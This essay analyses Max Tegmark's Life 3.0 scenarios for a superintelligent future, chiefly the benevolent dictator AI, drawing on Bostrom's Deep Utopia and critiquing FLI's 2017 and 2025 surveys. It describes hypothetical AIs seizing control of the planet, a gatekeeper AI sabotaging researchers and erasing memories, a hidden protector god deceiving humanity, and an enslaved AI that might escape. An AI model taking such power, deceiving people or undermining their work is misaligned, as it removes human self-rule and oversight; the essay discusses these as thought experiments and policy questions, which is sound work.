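Tegmark suggests that some people would be dissatisfied because there is no real point in doing science when the AI has already found the answers, or in inventing anything useful when they can get it from the AI by asking. People can still climb rocks or rediscover known results, but they all know that this is only entertainment.

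Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores this problem by imagining a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means there are no jobs left, which a culture of hobbies, art and conversation could deal with. Deep redundancy means there's no practical reason even to improve yourself. You needn't exercise, because tiny robots can condition your body while you sleep, and you needn't study, because an AI can edit the knowledge into your brain.

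Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical needs hold our lives together much as an exoskeleton holds an insect together. He is nevertheless optimistic about living without them. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and that it would be better still if it came from contemplating beauty or understanding the truth. He also thinks that people can create artificial purposes. Golfers want to get a ball into a series of holes, but only by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops the ball in for them is no help. (Golf is also one of the things Barnes's protagonist gets tired of, so it may not be enough for eternity.)

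This is a fairly good answer to Tegmark's point about entertainment. Climbing a mountain is just as hard when there's an easier way up, and chess players kept playing after computers started beating them. Rediscovering a theorem can be as hard as discovering it was. Rediscovery doesn't add to everyone else's knowledge, but most people who study mathematics today don't add to it either.

Other people can supply purposes that are less artificial. If a friend wants you to write a speech for their wedding, you can't satisfy them by getting an AI to write it, however good the speech is. Some traditions continue only if people keep them up themselves. Bostrom suspects there are also many "quiet values", such as honouring your ancestors or giving your life a beautiful shape, which we overlook because we have more urgent things to do. He compares them to stars, which we can't see during the day.

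This won't be enough for some people. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life involves producing something of value, which is impossible if human effort is completely redundant. According to Hammerton, Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for meaning, and that a great deal of pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor shows how to weigh meaning against the other things that make a life go well.

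Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from your genes and training plan exactly how much you'd lift in two years, there would be little reason to watch. The reviewer is keener on Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended and you really die if you fall into a crevasse. The reviewer also imagines a farming village where people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. In the dictator AI's traditional sector, you can grow your own corn, but you'll still have food even if the crop fails.

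The AI could presumably set up a sector with real danger, but it would then have to watch people die whom it could easily save, including some who changed their minds while falling. Whether to allow that is a difficult question. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that politics could give people something worthwhile to do in utopia because such questions would remain open. In Tegmark's world, the AI answers them. It could let people decide at least some of them without making anyone poor or ill, which would give the silent dissenters some of what they want and the bored something to do.

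## How it compares with the other scenarios, and how readers voted

People in several of Tegmark's other futures decide more for themselves but give something up in return. The table compares seven of the other futures with the benevolent dictatorship. The remaining four are hardly appealing alternatives. Humanity dies out in the conquerors, descendants and self-destruction scenarios. In the reversion scenario, an engineered pandemic kills most people and robots send the survivors back to medieval farming.

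| Scenario | Who rules | Do people know? | Gained compared with the dictatorship | Lost compared with the dictatorship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | Property owners, the richest of them AIs | Yes | Freedom to use your property as you like | Protection from poverty and cruelty |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans | Yes | Self-rule, and inventions left to make | Superintelligent technology, and perhaps stability |
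| Gatekeeper | Humans, except on one subject | Probably, but they may not notice when it acts | Self-rule in nearly everything | The AI's help and protection |
| Protector god | A hidden AI | Many doubt that it exists | A sense of purpose and control | Honesty, advanced technology and some lives |
| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | Depends on the controllers | Human rule | Safety from bad rulers, and some technology |
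| Zookeeper | One AI | Yes | Nothing obvious | The AI's concern for human happiness |
| 1984 | A human bureaucracy | Yes, but not what it hides from them | Rule by humans, though nobody can change the rules | Everything superintelligence could provide |

### More freedom, less protection

In the libertarian utopia, many superintelligences share the Earth with humans, cyborgs and uploads, and the only law protects private property. Some humans live in zones where they have agreed never to sell land to non-humans. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy. Most landowners there have sold a little in exchange for an income that will support them and their descendants forever.

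Tegmark doesn't say what happens to people who had no land to sell, but he expects some people may live in squalor or indentured servitude. The worst case in *Life 3.0* is a psychopath who gets hold of an uploaded copy of an enemy and legally tortures it in a virtual world. The dictator AI's ban on harming people would prevent this, provided the AI counts an upload as a person.

Tegmark says the benevolent dictatorship and the libertarian utopia differ in who is in charge and what the goal is. In the libertarian utopia, owners decide what to do with their property, while the dictator AI sets one goal for the whole planet. Most humans would have little influence over the planet in either world, though, even in the libertarian utopia, where the ratio of the AIs' wealth to theirs is far larger than the ratio of Bill Gates's wealth to a homeless person's.

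The dictator AI at least aims for people to do well, whereas it's also unclear why these AIs would go on respecting the property of people they don't need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has suggested that they'd respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that our DNA created us, and we aren't grateful enough to it to give up birth control. Even AIs that obeyed the law could gradually buy the remaining land, since someone determined never to sell may change their mind when their child is ill.

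The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). People have abolished property, robots build whatever anyone wants from free designs, and everyone receives a monthly income. There is no superintelligence, so humans still invent things. Brain argues that they'd invent more if they didn't have to earn a living. This would suit residents of the dictatorship who are bored because the AI has already discovered everything.

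It might not suit people who dislike surveillance. Brain's characters use a network of neural implants called Vertebrane, whose computers monitor what people see and hear. If someone seems about to commit a crime, the system temporarily takes away their control of their muscles. The implants are gentler than a bracelet that can kill its wearer, but even harder to remove.

Tegmark has two other objections. The robots seem fairly intelligent, yet everyone treats them as slaves and assumes they aren't conscious. The society may also be unstable, because nothing in the novel explains why nobody has built a superintelligence. Some of the novel's characters already live almost entirely in virtual reality and regard their bodies as a distraction. They might replace their bodies with life support, then upload their brains, then upgrade the uploads. Somebody who chooses the egalitarian utopia could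 therefore end up in one of the other scenarios.

### Less interference, or less visible interference

A gatekeeper AI enforces one of the dictator AI's universal rules, the ban on rival superintelligences, and otherwise interferes as little as it can. It might start by spreading the idea that humans should run their own affairs. If some researchers tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the gatekeeper would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it.

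The gatekeeper has a much simpler goal than the dictator AI, which is an important advantage. It can't impose a mistaken theory of the good life on anyone because it doesn't have a theory of the good life. Its makers would still have to ensure that it kept its goal as it became smarter, and they'd have to define "as little as possible". (Is it a smaller interference to erase a scientist's memories or to lock up the laboratory?)

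The gatekeeper's only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence, so it wouldn't stop people from causing terrible suffering or even from going extinct. It would also block technology that only a superintelligence could develop, which might mean that humans never leave the Solar System.

The protector god cares about people but hides from them, and it intervenes only in ways that let them feel they control their own destiny. Tegmark imagines that it could have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, and that it might send people ideas for inventions while they sleep.

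To stay hidden, the protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen. Tegmark compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew about German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only some of them so that Germany wouldn't realise they had broken the code. The protector god also has to hold back technology so that people can feel useful. The dictator AI could use a new cure for a childhood cancer immediately, but the protector god would have to wait until human researchers could believably have found it themselves, and children would die in the meantime.

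In exchange, people get only a feeling of control. On Pettit's account of freedom, they're no freer than the dictator AI's subjects, since the hidden AI could interfere with them just as easily. The protector god avoids the problem of the silent dissenters by keeping people from knowing there is anything to dissent from, and I count that against it.

### Humans with the same powers

Some people would rather have the technology of superintelligence and keep humans in charge, as in the enslaved god scenario. How good that scenario is depends on who controls the AI. The controllers could abolish poverty and disease, or they could make everyone else fight as gladiators. Cautious controllers would use only inventions they could understand and build themselves, so their technology would be less advanced than the dictator AI's.

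Good controllers have to be followed by more good controllers. Tegmark points out that most organisations fall apart within decades, and that the Catholic Church is the only one to have lasted two thousand years. His chapter covers the next 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. If there were a 2% chance in each generation that the controllers would become tyrants whom nobody could remove, the chance of avoiding permanent tyranny for that long would be 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.03%.

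On these numbers, handing power to an AI with a 50% chance of being permanently friendly would be safer in the long run. But people who care mostly about their own lifetimes might reasonably prefer a 2% risk of tyranny to a 50% risk of disaster. The comparison also assumes that a friendly AI stays friendly, which Tegmark finds the hardest part to guarantee.

The enslaved god may be suffering too. If it's conscious, its owners are keeping a mind in solitary confinement and making it work for them forever. They could try to build one that isn't conscious, but Tegmark calls this a risky gamble. If such an AI escaped and killed everyone, the universe might have no conscious beings left. The dictator AI isn't anyone's prisoner, so its subjects don't have to worry that it's suffering in captivity.

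In the 1984 scenario, humans use surveillance rather than a superintelligent AI to prevent superintelligence. Tegmark quotes Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in the East German secret police, who complained that his department could spy on only forty phones at a time. A modern state could record every call in the world. Tegmark's version has no dictator, and people keep one another in check through a bureaucracy whose rules nobody can change.

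Life in this state resembles life under the dictator AI in some ways. Everybody is under surveillance, building a superintelligence is illegal, and people who want a more open society survive only if they keep quiet. But the state can't offer the dictator AI's cures and luxuries, and it lies more. It has deleted the idea of superintelligence from historical records, so most people don't know what they're missing. The dictator AI, by contrast, tells people that it rules them and teaches every child about the other sectors.

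### Zoos and Maslow's pyramid

The zookeeper AI keeps some humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas in zoos. Tegmark notes that zoos today try to make their visitors happy rather than their pandas, so he expects the humans in this scenario to have less fulfilling lives than they could have. They get food, safety and just enough variety to make them interesting to watch.

Tegmark also calls the dictator AI's Earth a zoo, though a highly enriched one ("enrichment" is what zookeepers call the toys and puzzles that stop animals from getting bored). The comparison works quite well, since the dictator AI's Earth has separate enclosures and a keeper who controls breeding. The main difference is that the dictator AI runs its zoo for the benefit of the animals.

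An AI designed to be friendly could also end up as a zookeeper. In one version Tegmark describes, people design an AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It puts them in a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for something else. Its makers meant well, but they gave it a cruder goal than the dictator AI's makers did.

The dictatorship might also drift in this direction if nearly everyone chose to live in the virtual sector. It would then be hard to distinguish from the happiness factory, except that people could leave.

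Tegmark explains the differences between these AIs using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, usually drawn as a pyramid with food and safety at the bottom, love and esteem in the middle, and self-fulfilment at the top. He uses it twice in *Life 3.0* and puts the dictator AI in a slightly different place each time.

Tegmark says that in the pyramid of human needs, the dictator AI flawlessly meets the basic ones at the bottom, among which he includes various forms of pleasure, while the protector god tries to provide meaning and purpose. When he adds the zookeeper to the comparison, he says that the three AIs focus on three different levels. The zookeeper now covers the bottom, and the dictator AI moves up to "education and fun".

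These descriptions can both be true, because an AI could meet the basic needs perfectly and also aim higher. But education and fun aren't a level of Maslow's pyramid, and Tegmark says nothing about how well the dictator AI does on love and esteem. He also says most of its subjects find their lives meaningful, which would put them near the top. The pyramid is probably best used as a rough way to compare the three AIs, not as a measurement of how good life is under each.

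Maslow thought that people generally start to care about higher needs once they've met the more basic ones. If so, it isn't surprising that people who have everything else complain about a lack of meaning. Davey's *Transcript* (2017) records an interview from when the book came out, in which Tegmark makes a similar point by mentioning medieval princes who had all the money they needed and destroyed themselves with opium. But Maslow's ordering also counts in favour of the dictator AI. Someone who is starving or seriously ill will usually want food or treatment before a sense of purpose, and the protector god may make them wait for that help.

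### The 2017 survey

Tegmark didn't claim to know which future was best. He told interviewer Ariel Conn that he wrote the scenarios because most visions of the future are gloomy. He said that if a student told him she expected in twenty years to have cancer or to have been run over by a tractor, he'd think this was a terrible way to plan a career. He invited people to discuss their hopes on a website.

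The Future of Life Institute ran a survey to go with the book. The results page, Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), dates from 15 August and covers the first 14,866 respondents. The survey asked when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether this would be good. Most of the other questions were close to the seven at the start of chapter 5, though the consciousness question was about a personal AI helper. Finally, the survey asked which of the twelve scenarios people preferred.

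The page shows the answers as charts, without percentages in the text. There doesn't seem to be a written figure for the benevolent dictator anywhere else, so its popularity is unclear. SuperSummary's *Chapter 5 Summary & Analysis*, a study guide to the book, says that the egalitarian utopia was the most popular choice in a poll by Tegmark, but gives no number or source.

Even if the study guide is right, coming first among twelve options may not mean much. If each voter picked one scenario, the winner could have had less than 9% of the vote. Similar scenarios can also split the vote. Suppose 45% of voters want a friendly superintelligence to run the world, and they divide equally between three versions of it. Each version would get 15%, so a scenario without superintelligence could win with 16%.

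The larger problem is that the respondents chose themselves. For a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*),

which is about 0.8 percentage points when *n* = 14,866. This formula says nothing about a survey that people find because they're interested in the subject. The institute advertised this one to its own subscribers, for example in Kumar's *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*, and the book sent its readers to the website.

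If a share *a* of the public likes a scenario, and people who like it are *r* times as likely to take the survey as everyone else, then its share of the responses will be about

*ra* / (*ra* + 1 − *a*).

A scenario that 20% of the public likes would get 43% of the responses if its fans were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Collecting ten times as many responses wouldn't correct this bias.

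It also isn't clear how voters understood the scenarios. The results page recommends chapter 5 but also links to Conn's one-page summary. The summary's entry for the benevolent dictator leaves out the bracelet, the executions and the boredom, and its entry for the egalitarian utopia lists no drawbacks. Conn told Tegmark in the interview that each scenario had sounded nice until the part about its pitfalls, so people who read only the summary might well have voted differently after reading the chapter.

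We could still learn something from the survey about the people who took it, such as how many of those who chose the benevolent dictator also said that machines should be in control. If many of them wanted humans in control, they probably liked the luxury more than the dictatorship. Tegmark's friends and colleagues didn't agree on a favourite either, and he found that people who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it.

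### The 2025 poll and the call for a prohibition

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Seventy-three percent supported strong regulation and 12% opposed it, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The most popular reasons not to develop advanced AI involved human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power.

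This poll was about how companies should develop AI, whereas the 2017 survey was about what kind of world people wanted. Someone could want a long delay and still hope to live under a benevolent dictator afterward. The 64% combines people who want to wait with people who never want superhuman AI, so it doesn't show how many would eventually accept it.

The dictator AI is safe, if you accept Tegmark's description, but it may not count as "controllable", because nobody can control it after the handover. If respondents meant that people should always be able to switch the AI off, the enslaved god might satisfy them but the benevolent dictator wouldn't. Both might satisfy them if they only meant that the AI's makers should be able to choose its goals.

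The institute released the poll with a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. By 1 November 2025 the statement had over 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter.

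Tegmark, the institute's president, told the press that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to be everyone except the 5% who supported fast development, so it presumably includes people with no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of how many wanted to stop.

The Omegas would have met neither of the statement's conditions, because they built Prometheus in secret without asking anyone. Most people approve of the dictator AI afterwards, but the statement requires public support while people can still refuse.

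Tegmark's emphasis has changed since 2017. Kumar's *FLI September, 2017 Newsletter* links to a *Guardian* interview whose headline quotes Tegmark as saying that machines taking control "doesn't have to be a bad thing". This view is consistent with supporting the ban, because the ban is conditional. In the 2017 interview with Conn, he already said that the decision to create superintelligence should be the most carefully researched one we ever make.

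The ban is harder to reconcile with what Tegmark wrote about the 1984 scenario. He argued that the only viable way to give up technology broadly is through a global totalitarian state, because any country that refuses to give it up will become rich and powerful enough to take over. His example is the First Opium War. China had invented gunpowder but lost to Britain because Britain had put more effort into developing guns.

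The ban is much narrower than the relinquishment he had in mind, since it covers one technology and leaves people free to build other kinds of AI. But a country that secretly built a superintelligence it could control would gain a bigger advantage than Britain ever had. The best reply is that the country probably couldn't control it. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, says that superintelligence would be a power we could "neither understand nor control". A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, and stopping it wouldn't take a totalitarian state, but one that expected its superintelligence to be obedient or benevolent would be much harder to stop.
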